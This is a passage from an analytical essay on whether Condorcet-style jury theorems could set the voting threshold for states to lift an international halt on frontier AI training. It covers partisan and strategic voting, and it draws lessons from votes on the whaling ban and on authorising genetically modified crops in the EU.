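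| Six for resuming | 4 yes, 5 no | 40% | 90% | 52% |
| Four against | 10 yes, 1 no | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Three on each side | 7 yes, 2 no | 88% | 23% | 3% |

For a given vote, each partisan for resuming lowers the margin among the evidence-following states by one, and each partisan against raises it by one. If there are equal numbers on each side, the posterior after a ten-to-five vote is therefore the same as it would be with no partisans. But the partisans make it harder to lift the halt when resuming is safe, because fewer states respond to the evidence.

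If the parties knew how many partisans there were, they could adjust the threshold. For 95 percent confidence, they would need all fifteen yes votes if six states were partisans for resuming, and ten if four were partisans against it. The threshold of twelve from Condorcet's formula would be wrong in both cases. With six partisans for resuming, a vote of twelve to three would leave the posterior at 77 percent, and with four against, at most eleven states would vote yes.

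With six partisans for resuming and four against, no threshold could bring the posterior to 95 percent. Only five states would follow the evidence, and even if all five voted yes, the posterior would be 88 percent. At least eight of the fifteen states must follow the evidence for the posterior to reach 95 percent.

These figures still assume that the evidence-following states judge independently. If they all relied on the shared evidence from the running example, the table's 97 percent posterior would fall to about 80 percent.

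The parties probably wouldn't know who the partisans were. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that there are six partisans for resuming or four against. After a vote of ten to five for resuming, the outsider's posterior is 44 percent. That is much closer to the 40 percent it would be if the six were known to be present than to the 97 percent it would be if the four were. Exactly ten yes votes are about fifteen times as likely with the six partisans as with the four, so the result is evidence that the six are present.

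An outsider might also suspect, without being sure, that a particular state is a partisan for resuming. If the chance of that is even, a yes vote from the state multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.14, compared with 1.5 for a state known to follow the evidence. A no vote still divides the odds by 1.5, because a partisan for resuming would never vote no. These numbers are the same as for allies that copy a leader half the time. So if people suspect the United States of wanting to resume whatever the evidence, an American vote to continue the halt would be more informative than an American vote to end it.

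A state with an interest in the result is not necessarily a partisan, though. France could want to compete at the frontier and still vote no if the tests were alarming. Government speeches show something about what governments want, but much less about what evidence would change their minds.

### If each state judges its own interest

In 1986, the political scientist Nicholas Miller showed that Condorcet's theorem can also apply to voters with different interests. Each voter still has a correct answer, but it can differ from one voter to another. For Japan, the correct vote is the one that is best for Japan.

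Suppose resuming would benefit ten of the fifteen states and harm the other five, and each state judges its own interest correctly with probability 0.6. On average, six of the ten and two of the five will vote yes, for a total of eight. A simple majority then favours resuming about 61 percent of the time. As the group grows with the same proportions, the average yes vote stays at about 53 percent, and the chance that a majority favours resuming approaches 1.

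This is a good result for anyone who wants to know what serves most states. But the ten might benefit from resuming because they sell chips or expect to win a technological race. Their votes could all be correct about their own interests without providing any evidence about whether resuming is safe. Even a huge majority would then show only that resuming served most states' interests.

Wording the ballot carefully might help a little. In their survey *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann note that whether a vote has a factual answer arguably depends on the question. In their example, Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, asking voters which outcome they prefer is different from asking which is better, or better for the United Kingdom. Similarly, the parties could ask whether resuming is safe for the world rather than whether each government wants it. However, a government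 could still vote for its own interest, and no one could easily prove that it had.

### When states want opposite things

National interests can conflict so directly that one group wants to end the halt in exactly the circumstances in which another doesn't. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, give the example of a community voting on a housing tax without knowing whether it will raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it raises rents, and tenants want it if it lowers them. Each resident's private hunch about the effect is some evidence but may be wrong.

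Deng and colleagues want the vote to produce the informed majority decision, the option that more than half the residents would choose if they knew the effect. If all the residents are landlords, voting on their hunches can achieve this in a large community. If some are tenants, the tenants may vote as a bloc to prevent it. Deng and colleagues therefore look for stable results, in which no group of voters could do better by changing its votes together.

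They find that under majority voting, if the larger group's share is above a critical level, every stable result leads to the informed majority decision with high probability. Below that level, no stable result exists. They also design a procedure that sometimes works with a smaller majority group and makes it stable for voters to report their hunches truthfully. But they prove, under mild assumptions, that no procedure can reliably produce the informed majority decision if the two groups are too close in size.

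States might divide in this way over who would win a resumed race, but not over safety itself, because no government wants to resume only if it will end in disaster. Suppose one bloc wants to resume if the United States would stay ahead, another wants to resume if China would overtake it, and no one is sure which would happen. If each member of the larger bloc judges this correctly with probability 0.6, about 60 percent of them will vote for what their bloc really wants. The smaller bloc can defeat them by voting the same way every time. In a large group, the larger bloc can prevent this only if 60 percent of its members make up more than half of all voters, so it needs more than five-sixths of the voters. If its members were right 90 percent of the time, it would need only about 56 percent.

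With fifteen states and a competence of 0.6, three determined opponents would be enough to leave the other twelve short of a majority on average. In Deng and colleagues' model, every voter also has its own private hunch. But states that relied on the same intelligence about the race would make the same mistakes, and enlarging the bloc would not prevent them.

### Wouldn't a catastrophe harm every state?

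Partisan voting may seem unlikely when the danger is human extinction, since no country would gain from winning a race to build the AI that killed everyone. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the risks of frontier AI are global and that no country can contain them alone, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). On this view, national interests largely coincide on the question that matters, so we can treat all fifteen states as evidence-following.

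In the running example, suppose a government starts at even odds that resuming is safe and reads the shared evidence perfectly. If the evidence points to danger, the probability that resuming is safe falls to 11 percent. The government would then still want to resume only if it considered waiting needlessly more than eight times as bad as resuming unsafely. Hardly any government would think that when the danger is extinction, so the benefits of resuming are unlikely to be enough on their own to make a government a partisan for resuming.

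But governments may disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", although he has more recently described the risks as manageable. Suppose that before seeing the evidence, one government is 99.5 percent sure that resuming is safe and another is 50 percent sure. Both want to avoid extinction, require 95 percent confidence in safety to vote to resume, and read the shared evidence perfectly.

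If the evidence points to danger, the first government is still 96 percent confident and votes to resume. If the evidence points to safety, the second reaches only 82 percent and votes to continue the halt. Neither vote depends on the evidence, so both governments are partisan states in practice, although neither pursues a selfish interest. At this standard of confidence, only governments that start between about 81 and 99.3 percent confident would vote according to the evidence. States that share a fear of catastrophe can still become partisans if their initial beliefs are far enough apart.

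States may also place different values on delay. The World Bank has estimated that AI could let developing countries gain a century's worth of development in a decade if they improve power supplies, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Sub-Saharan Africa is much lower, at about 4 percent of extra output over a decade. A government that believed the World Bank might see a needless year of waiting as a terrible loss. But a halt on training would still allow the use of existing models, so a poor country might get much of the benefit while the halt continued. Uncertainty about how much it would lose gives governments another reason to disagree.

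Even states that agree on the risk, and would all suffer equally in a catastrophe, can vote differently. Suppose everyone knows that resuming carries a 2 percent risk of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100 units of whatever it values, so each state's expected loss is two units. Leaving this risk aside, ten states each expect to gain 2.5 units from resuming, and the other five expect to gain nothing. The ten vote yes and the five vote no. If lifting the halt requires ten votes, it is lifted, even though the fifteen states together have an expected loss of 30 units and an expected gain of only 25.

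If the parties had agreed when they signed that "safe" meant a risk below 1 percent, the ten would also have given the wrong answer to the question on the ballot. Someone who knew what each state stood to gain could learn from its yes vote only that it estimated the risk to be below 2.5 percent. This is evidence about safety, but it doesn't show that the risk is below 1 percent.

The argument that everyone would suffer is also weaker for harms other than extinction. Bengio named three major threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI systems and concentration of power. A pandemic made with AI or a system that nobody could control might harm every country. But concentrated power would benefit whoever held it, so a government that expected to hold that power might not consider this threat a reason to continue the halt.

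## Would states that all want the right answer vote as they believe?

Suppose all fifteen governments want to lift the halt if they can be 95 percent confident that resuming is safe, and to continue it otherwise. Each has its own evidence, which points the right way with probability 0.6, independently of the others' evidence. An honest state votes yes when its own evidence favours safety and no when it doesn't.

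Condorcet's theorem assumes honest voting. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that honest voting can be irrational even when all voters want the same thing. A voter who cares only about the result should consider what the other votes would have to be for its own vote to change the result.

### When one vote decides

If lifting the halt requires unanimity, France's vote changes the outcome only if the other fourteen states have all voted yes. Suppose France's own evidence, taken alone, would leave it only 40 percent confident that resuming is safe. If the other fourteen voted honestly, their votes raise the odds of safety to about 292 to 1, and France's evidence lowers them only to 195 to 1. France should then be 99.5 percent confident that resuming is safe, so it should vote yes despite its own evidence.

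Even in a secret ballot, France can reason that its vote makes no difference if any of the other fourteen states has voted no. It should therefore choose the vote that would be best if all fourteen had voted yes.

But Japan and the other states can reason the same way, which undermines the argument. If every state voted yes whatever its evidence, France would learn nothing from fourteen yes votes and would be back at 40 percent. In the stable outcome, which game theorists call an equilibrium, states with reassuring evidence always vote yes and states with alarming evidence sometimes do.

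To find how often, let s be the chance that a state with alarming evidence votes yes. A state then votes yes with probability 0.6 + 0.4s if resuming is safe and 0.4 + 0.6s if it is not. France will be willing to vote either way only if a decisive vote would leave it exactly 95 percent confident, at odds of 19 to 1:

(0.4/0.6) × [(0.6 + 0.4s)/(0.4 + 0.6s)]^14 = 19

At the solution, states ignore alarming evidence about a quarter of the time. A unanimous yes vote then gives a posterior of 97.3 percent, compared with 99.8 percent if every state votes honestly.

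A low threshold has the opposite effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of eleven jurors who decide by simple majority. A juror whose evidence suggests guilt has a decisive vote only if the other ten are split five to five. The evidence as a whole is then six to five for guilt, which is hardly enough to convict, so the juror votes to acquit. If all eleven reason like this, they acquit even when each of them has evidence of guilt.

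Fifteen states voting by simple majority would not go quite that far, but those with reassuring evidence would usually vote no. In equilibrium, the fifteen would lift the halt in only about one in 10,000 votes held when resuming was safe, compared with 9 percent under a threshold of twelve. Lowering the threshold from twelve to a simple majority would therefore make the halt harder to end.

With a threshold of twelve votes, honest voting is an equilibrium. France's vote is decisive if eleven of the others have voted yes and three no. If its evidence is reassuring, the total is twelve to three, which is enough for 95 percent confidence, so it should vote yes. If its evidence is alarming, the total is eleven to four, which is just short of that, so it should vote no. The threshold from the jury theorem is also the one at which states can safely vote as their evidence suggests. But this works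 only if the parties have estimated competence almost exactly.

Voting can still be useful when states reason this way. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, proves that whenever honest voters would do better on average than any one of them alone, strategic voters with the same goal can do so too. The best combination of voting strategies available to them is an equilibrium, because no one who shares the goal could gain by departing from it. But strategic voting makes the result harder to interpret, because inferring a posterior from a vote of twelve to three requires knowing how often the states voted against their own evidence.

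A public roll call would not necessarily help. In *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999), a survey of this research, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer report a finding by Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione that voters may behave the same way when they vote in turn as when they vote simultaneously. Later voters in a roll call see the earlier votes, but voters in a simultaneous vote already choose as if the other votes had fallen so that their own would decide the outcome.

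States with poor evidence might also prefer to abstain, to avoid outvoting better-informed ones. But under a rule that requires twelve yes votes out of fifteen, abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

### Can unanimity convict more innocent people?

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant, even though the rule seems to protect the innocent. In their model, all jurors need to be equally confident of guilt before they want to convict. Each receives one private piece of evidence, which points to guilt or innocence and is right with a fixed probability, independently of the others' evidence. They then vote at the same time, without having talked.

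Suppose twelve jurors each have evidence that is right 80 percent of the time and want to convict only if they are 90 percent sure of guilt. If seven votes are enough to convict, honest voting is an equilibrium, and the jury convicts 0.4 percent of innocent defendants and acquits 2 percent of guilty ones. If conviction must be unanimous, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict more than half the time, because they assume that the other eleven have found evidence of guilt. The jury then convicts 0.7 percent of innocent defendants and acquits 65 percent of guilty ones.

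A rule requiring eight votes to convict protects innocent defendants better than either of the other two rules. As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant falls toward zero under rules well short of unanimity, but not under unanimity.

The model carries over to a halt if "convict" becomes "resume" and "innocent" becomes "unsafe". In both cases the grave error is to act when one should not, and too few votes leave the default in place. But whether unanimity is more dangerous depends on how competent the states are. For fifteen states that require 95 percent confidence and vote strategically, the model gives these results:

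| Competence | Yes votes needed | Chance of resuming if unsafe | Chance of continuing the halt if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 0.19% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 0.01% | 99.5% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.08% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 0.16% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 15 | 0.27% | 72% |

When competence is 0.8, each increase in the threshold makes both kinds of error more likely. Unanimity leads the states to resume wrongly more than three times as often as a rule of nine votes. At 0.6, the famous result fails. Strategic voting makes unanimity over a hundred times riskier than it would be with honest voters, but unanimity is still less risky than a rule of twelve votes because the states almost never resume under it. Unanimity becomes more dangerous than the jury theorem's threshold only when competence exceeds roughly 0.77.

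Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result shows that the parties could not count on a stricter voting rule to make an AI halt safer, though it does not prove that a unanimity rule would make the halt unsafe. The two-member Council in MIRI's draft is a special case, because the other member's single yes vote can at most cancel a member's own doubts.

A halt also differs from a trial in that states that vote to continue it can vote again, whereas an acquittal is final. If that led them to consider resuming too early 250 times as bad as waiting another year, they would require 99.6 percent confidence to resume. France, which is 99.5 percent confident despite its alarming evidence, would then have good reason to vote no. Unanimity would be the right rule, and honest voting would be an equilibrium.

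Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, study committees that can keep gathering evidence until a large enough majority agrees. They find that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and that simple majorities are more vulnerable to impatient members. Their model fits a halt better than a model of a single vote does, if new evidence keeps arriving during the halt.

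The states' evidence must also be independent for the decisive-vote argument to work as described. If the states all relied on the shared evidence from the running example, even fourteen yes votes could not raise France's confidence above 82 percent. France would then never want to cast the deciding vote to resume, no matter how reassuring it found the evidence.

### Do people vote this way?

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six subjects had to decide which of two jars they had been given. Each subject saw one ball drawn from the jar, which pointed to the right answer 70 percent of the time. The groups decided by majority or unanimity, and some held a straw poll first.

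Under unanimity without a straw poll, between a third and a half of the subjects whose ball suggested "innocent" voted to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts 31 percent in groups of three and 65 percent in groups of six. The subjects therefore voted strategically, but those in the larger groups did so less often than the model predicts. The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well, because groups voting under unanimity made fewer wrong convictions than groups voting by majority, although the theory predicts more.

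Random mistakes could explain this. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's survey describes the behaviour in such experiments as strategic voting plus some error. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction. If each of fifteen states had a 5 percent chance of voting no through confusion or domestic politics, unanimity would fail 54 percent of the time even if all fifteen meant to vote yes. Because the model assumes perfectly consistent voters, it may overstate the danger of unanimity and understate how hard unanimity is to reach.

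The subjects in that experiment knew how reliable their evidence was, but governments would not. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld this information and found that people still voted strategically. A voter can treat fourteen other yes votes as evidence without an exact figure for competence.

Strategic voting under unanimity arises partly because members must cast the same no vote whether they are mildly doubtful or seriously alarmed. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, compared unanimity with a majority rule that also gave each member a veto. A member with mild doubts could vote no and leave the decision to the majority, while one with strong evidence against the proposal could veto it. The veto rule did better, as theory predicts. However, some subjects seemed to vote honestly rather than strategically,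 and the results suggested that how the rule was described affected how people used it.

### What talking first changes

Governments would almost certainly discuss lifting a halt before voting on it. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds discussion to the jury model and finds that honest voting can then be an equilibrium, even under unanimity, if the jurors want similar enough things.

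Suppose the fifteen states tell each other truthfully what their evidence suggests. They then have the same information and require the same confidence, so they reach the same conclusion. All fifteen vote yes if at least twelve of the fifteen pieces of evidence are reassuring, and no otherwise. The result is therefore the same whether the treaty requires eight, twelve or fifteen votes.

This is good for the decision but makes it hard to derive a threshold from a jury theorem, because every threshold would give the same result. The vote count would also reveal less about the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as adding arrows to a diagram of causes, so that a source that once influenced one voter now influences them all. A vote of fifteen to nil after a full discussion might follow from evidence that was split twelve to three. An outsider who saw only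 the vote should be about 98 percent confident that resuming was safe, rather than the 99.8 percent that fifteen independent yes votes would justify.

Coughlan also considers juries that need unanimity either to convict or to acquit, with a new trial if they fail to agree. A juror can then be decisive by completing either a unanimous conviction or a unanimous acquittal. Being decisive no longer implies that the others have found evidence of guilt, so jurors have less reason to discount their own evidence. Most draft halt agreements lack this symmetry, because a single yes vote among fourteen noes does not affect the outcome.

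In 2007, Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv extended the result about discussion to groups whose members want different things. They proved that if members can communicate before voting, every threshold short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. Suppose discussion can lead fifteen states to some decision under a rule of eight votes. They can reach the same decision under a rule of twelve by agreeing on it and then all voting for it. No state can change the result alone, because the other fourteen votes decide it under either rule. Under a unanimity rule, however, one state can still block the proposal.

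The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, not which one the states will choose. It also assumes that a state will vote for a decision it dislikes when its vote won't change the result, but a government that opposed resuming would probably want its no vote on record. Governments might also stop talking once they had enough votes, in which case a rule of eight would produce less discussion than a rule of twelve.

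*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in groups whose members had common interests and in groups whose members had conflicting ones. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different results, as the theory predicts. With discussion, the results were much more alike, though some differences remained, and decisions improved under all three rules. Subjects generally told each other the truth about their evidence.

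Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. The need to persuade every holdout is sometimes said to encourage discussion, but members may not want to share what they know with someone who holds a veto.

### Why a government might conceal its evidence

Suppose all states want to avoid a catastrophe, but France requires 90 percent confidence that resuming is safe and Japan requires 99. Lifting the halt requires unanimity. Thirteen of fifteen pieces of evidence are reassuring, which puts the probability of safety at 98.9 percent, so France wants to resume but Japan would refuse. If France holds one of the two alarming pieces, it has a reason to lie. Were it to report that piece as reassuring, Japan would count fourteen reassuring pieces, put the probability at 99.5 percent and vote to resume.

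A lower threshold can give Japan a reason to lie instead. Suppose the other fourteen states all share France's standard and a simple majority can lift the halt. If eleven pieces of evidence are reassuring, the probability of safety is 94.5 percent, and the others will lift the halt over Japan's objection. Japan can lower their estimate to 88 percent and keep the halt in place by reporting its own reassuring evidence as alarming.

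David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen proved in 2006 that unanimity is the worst voting rule for honest debate. Under unanimity, full honesty in debate is an equilibrium only if everyone knows that all the members want exactly the same thing. Whenever full honesty is possible under unanimity, it is possible under any other rule too. Under majority rule, full honesty can also be an equilibrium when members want somewhat different things, if they are unsure of each other's preferences.

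Uncertainty about how cautious other states are encourages honesty, because a state that wants to mislead the others needs to know in which direction to lie. Under majority rule, France may not know whether the state with the deciding vote is more or less cautious than France. A reassuring lie could persuade a less cautious state to resume when France would rather wait. Under unanimity, the most cautious state always decides, so every less cautious state knows to sound reassuring.

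This matters most for secret intelligence, which other governments cannot check. If everyone knows that Britain has tested a model, its refusal to publish the results will look suspicious. But if a British source inside a foreign laboratory reports an alarming failure, other governments may not know the source exists, so Britain can stay silent without appearing to hide anything. It may also have a legitimate reason for silence, since sharing the report could expose the source.

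Goeree and Yariv's subjects were more truthful than this theory might suggest, even when their interests conflicted. But they were strangers in a laboratory discussing coloured balls, with no sources to protect and little to lose, so their honesty is only weak evidence that governments would share secret intelligence on AI.

### Would governments care about voting truthfully?

Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that voters reason strategically in this way. The argument assumes that voters care only about whether the group decides correctly. If they also care even slightly about voting truthfully, that concern will usually prevail, because a single vote usually has very little chance of being decisive. Many voters may also not be sophisticated enough to reason strategically.

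This is convincing for national elections, in which a citizen may never cast a decisive vote, but less convincing for fifteen governments. If states vote honestly, each has about a 4 percent chance of being decisive when twelve votes are needed, and about a 16 percent chance under a simple majority. Foreign ministries employ people who could calculate these odds. When the outcome might be human extinction, even a 4 percent chance of deciding it is a strong reason for a state to vote for the best result rather than vote sincerely.

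Under unanimity, a given state has only about a one in 2,500 chance of being decisive if all vote honestly. That seems to favour Dietrich and Spiekermann, but the figure stops mattering once a state knows how the others will vote, and diplomats usually find this out before a ballot. If fourteen governments have announced that they will vote yes, the fifteenth knows that its vote is decisive.

Governments have a reason to vote truthfully that ordinary voters lack. A minister who votes to resume against the advice of the country's own experts will have to explain that vote if something goes wrong. The argument that fourteen other governments disagreed with those experts might be sound in probability theory, but it would be a poor defence before a parliamentary inquiry. This fear of blame would be strongest when the vote was decisive, so it could keep some governments honest in the cases where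 the theory predicts that they won't be.

The last holdout would also face pressure from the other fourteen. If it voted yes, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had learned from the others' judgments or given in.

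## What happened when states voted on other bans and authorisations using shared evidence?

No state has voted on ending an AI halt, but for decades states have voted on whether to lift a ban on whaling and whether to authorise genetically modified crops. In both cases scientists gave every government the same advice. If governments follow such advice, their votes should change when the evidence does. If they follow fixed interests or values, each state should vote the same way every year, and the result could be predicted with almost no knowledge of the scientific evidence.

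### The ban on commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for its member states. In 1982 it voted 25 to 7 to reduce every commercial limit to zero from 1986. Changing a limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so states that want to resume whaling need a large majority. The wording of the decision implied that better science might later justify limits above zero. Donovan and Hammond note in *Scientific Committee Handbook* that the whaling convention also requires the Commission to base changes to catch limits on scientific findings.

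The Commission's Scientific Committee, which had not recommended a blanket ban, spent over eight years working out how many whales could safely be caught. The resulting Revised Management Procedure would forbid any catch from a population below 54 percent of its pre-whaling size and set quotas that let populations grow above 70 percent. The committee had about a hundred members and backed the procedure unanimously, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. Finke wants experts to draw up similar technical conditions for an AI halt while it is in force.

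The Commission met in Kyoto in May 1993 and declined to adopt the procedure. The British scientist Philip Hammond resigned as chairman of the scientific committee. He told The Independent that the reasons were political and had nothing to do with science. In his resignation letter he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if the Commission treated its unanimous recommendations "with contempt".

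The majority had a better case than this suggests. Adopting the procedure would not have ended the ban, because members still had to agree on humane killing and on observers to check the catch. The worry about cheating was well founded, since Russian scientists soon revealed that Soviet fleets had concealed much of their catch for decades. The committee's unanimity may also have been weaker evidence than it looked. *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter to the newspaper, objected that nobody outside the committee had yet established what its computer simulations were supposed to show. If a hundred scientists rely on the same simulations, one error can mislead them all, just as shared evidence can mislead fifteen governments.

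The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial limit. IWC (1998) recorded that the zero limits of 1982 remained unchanged, and IWC (1999) explained that members first had to complete other work, including rules for inspectors and observers. Members still have not agreed on those rules. In July 2024 Wildlife and Countryside Link (2024), a coalition of British conservation groups, urged Britain to reject any attempt to restart the talks. So the parties to a ban can accept a technical test for relaxing it and still keep the ban in place by setting further conditions.

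Some members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) oppose whaling however well whale populations recover. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* states that Britain opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples. By 2015 the humpback whales of the Southern Hemisphere had recovered to about 70 percent of their numbers before whaling, according to an IWC meeting summary. A government that objects to killing whales at all can accept that figure and still vote no. Its vote goes against the scientists' advice, but not because it has misjudged the recovery.

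Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, counted how often each member voted with Japan, the leading pro-whaling state, between 1991 and 2006. None of the 25 members that did not receive foreign aid switched sides. Norway nearly always voted with Japan, while Britain did so on 4 of 163 proposals and the United States on 2.

In 2006, 21 of these richer members never voted with Japan. The Commission had about 70 members, so if all of them voted, 18 could block any change to the limits. At least four of the 21 would have had to change sides for the ban to end, whatever new evidence about whales emerged.

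A few members were less predictable. China agreed with Japan on none of the proposals in 1991, on 93 percent in 2001 and on 50 percent in 2006. Denmark's agreement with Japan varied between 21 and 67 percent. Governments that judged each proposal on its merits might vote like this, but Denmark also represents whale hunters in Greenland and the Faroe Islands, whose interests may explain some of its votes.

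In 2006, pro-whaling members of the International Whaling Commission won a vote, by 33 to 32, on a declaration that the ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary, though the declaration had no legal effect. The Commission had grown from 40 members to 70 since 1991, and most newcomers voted consistently with one side from the start. Even landlocked countries joined, with Mongolia and Mali on the pro-whaling side and Luxembourg and Slovakia on the other. Someone who applied Condorcet's theorem to the vote could have mistaken this change in membership for a change in the evidence about whales. In Condorcet's model, a larger group is more reliable because each new voter brings a new judgment of the question, but these voters mostly brought support for a side.

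Japan asked the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to allow commercial whaling again in 2018 and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the following July, as the IWC's *Withdrawal of the Government of Japan from the International Convention* (2019) confirms.

### Did Japan buy votes?

New Zealand's prime minister said in 2001 that Japan had been caught "red-handed" buying votes on whaling. *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (Miller and Dolsak, 2007) was among the first studies to test whether Japan gave more development aid to countries that voted with it. Dippel finds this early work unconvincing. It looked only at Japanese aid, so it could not show whether other donors had changed theirs at the same time. Its results also disappeared when Dippel repeated the analysis with standard statistical precautions.

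Dippel's own method uses the fact that the big donors disagree about whaling. Britain, France and the United States oppose it. If a country joins the pro-whaling bloc and Japan is buying votes, Japanese aid should rise while aid from the other three stays the same or falls. A country that was simply becoming more open to the world would probably get more from all four. Dippel compared their aid to 148 countries from 1982 to 2006, allowing for population, income, trade and how often each country agreed with each donor in the UN General Assembly. These are the estimated changes in yearly aid per inhabitant:

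| Time | Aid from Japan | Aid from Britain, France and the US (average per donor) |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before joining the bloc | no change | −$9 |
| One year before | no change | −$12 |
| One year after | +$9 | −$14 |
| Two years after | +$18 | −$18 |
| Three or more years after | +$18 | −$19 |

Japanese aid rose only after a country had joined, which looks like a reward. The increase was large compared with the $7 per inhabitant that Japan gave the average recipient, but it was cheap for Japan because the countries that most influence the estimate are small Caribbean islands. Dominica has about 70,000 people, so at $18 each its vote would have cost roughly $1.3 million a year.

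The other donors' aid began to fall three or four years before the countries joined, so the early cuts can't have been a punishment for how they voted. Once Dippel allows for this existing decline, the drop after joining disappears, although there are still signs of punishment among countries that were already members of the Commission. Japan may have recruited countries to which Western donors were already giving less aid.

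Another possible explanation is that governments losing Western support drew closer to Japan in general, which may have led to both the aid and the whaling votes. The study is observational, so it cannot rule this out. I still think vote-buying probably played a part, because Japanese aid didn't rise until after the countries had joined.

Anti-whaling countries also applied pressure. Dippel cites the lawyer David Caron, who concluded that Japan, Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union would have opted out of the ban and continued whaling if they hadn't feared sanctions such as trade restrictions. The United States had threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds. British diplomats reportedly persuaded many countries to join the anti-whaling side, though not with aid. In 2001 the Commission adopted *Resolution 2001-1*, which affirmed every country's right to decide its own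 policy "without undue interference or coercion".

Anyone using these votes to learn about whales would have to discount both sides' votes. Money explains only part of the voting pattern, because the richest members received no aid and their votes were the most rigid.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union's system is closer to the model of fully shared evidence. When a company wants to sell a genetically modified crop, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the crop's safety and publishes an opinion that every government receives. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then proposes a decision, and the member states vote on it. To approve or reject the proposal, they need a qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population.

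*EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) collects the results of 118 ballots on 50 crops between 2003 and 2015. The European Food Safety Authority had given each crop a favourable opinion. Member states still voted yes about 44 percent of the time and reached a qualified majority in just one ballot.

Honest misreading of the evidence cannot explain this. In Dietrich and List's model, states that read the same evidence make mistakes independently, so different states should err on different crops. Austria never voted yes. If it had a 60 percent chance of reading each favourable opinion correctly, its chance of never voting yes in the 57 ballots at the higher of the two voting stages would be effectively zero. Austria must have had a lasting reason for its votes, such as a stricter safety standard or an objection to the technology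 itself.

Smart and colleagues also tested whether votes depended more on the crop or on the state. They used a measure of fit that is 0 if a model predicts votes no better than the overall share of yes votes does, and 1 if it predicts them perfectly. At the higher stage, a model based only on which state was voting scored 0.44. Adding the year, the type of crop, its new trait, its intended use and the developer's home region raised the score only to 0.47. The comparison understates how much the state matters, because the method has to leave out states that always voted the same way, such as Austria.

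If the count is so easy to predict from the list of voters, an outsider can learn very little from it about the safety of a particular crop. This doesn't mean that governments ignore EFSA, because all 50 opinions were favourable and the ballots don't show how states would have voted after an unfavourable one. Perhaps the Netherlands, which consistently supported approval at the higher stage, would have voted no at once.

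Domestic politics explains much of the difference in how states voted. Mühlböck and Tosun (2018), in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, studied all the requests that national ministers voted on in the EU Council from 2004 to 2014. According to their summary, *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017), ministers were less likely to vote yes when their public was more worried about genetically modified crops. Ministers from green parties were more likely to vote no, while those from farmers' parties voted according to how farming was organised in their country. Ireland's position shifted when its government changed.

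This responsiveness isn't limited to crops. Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2017), in *Government responsiveness in the European Union*, found that governments respond to opinion at home when they vote on EU legislation generally. A government that follows public opinion may be serving its citizens well, but its vote is then evidence of what they think rather than of whether the crop is safe. The same could happen with AI if voters were much more or much less frightened than the evidence justified.

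The one sign of learning in the data is that, at the higher stage, the odds of a given state voting yes rose by about 14 percent a year. Governments may have been reassured to see other regions growing and eating these crops without obvious harm. They could see this because other countries had no ban. During a worldwide AI halt, there would be no such countries to observe.

New evidence about a single crop has also failed to break the deadlock. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member states opposed a modified maize called 1507, which EFSA had declared safe, as Steffen (2014) reports in *GMO crops 'not wanted'*. That was not enough to reject it. Researchers then published new studies of possible environmental harm from this kind of maize. EFSA reviewed them and stood by its advice in 2016, and the Commission put the maize to the states again, according to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and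 the potential impact of Brexit*. The states deadlocked again. Because the advice hadn't changed, this is only a weak test of whether votes follow evidence, but EFSA's review evidently did not persuade many of the opponents.

In 2026 the states were still deadlocked, this time over another maize, NK603 × T25. EFSA had issued a favourable opinion on it the previous November, but the states failed to reach a qualified majority in April and again in June, so the Commission renewed the authorisation itself. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026) objects to the renewal partly on scientific grounds, such as the lack of long-term toxicity studies. It also argues that imports put European farmers at a competitive disadvantage, and that farmers who grow such crops come to depend on herbicides. EFSA considers several of the wider environmental and economic effects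 to be outside its remit, so someone could vote no because of them without rejecting its opinion on safety.

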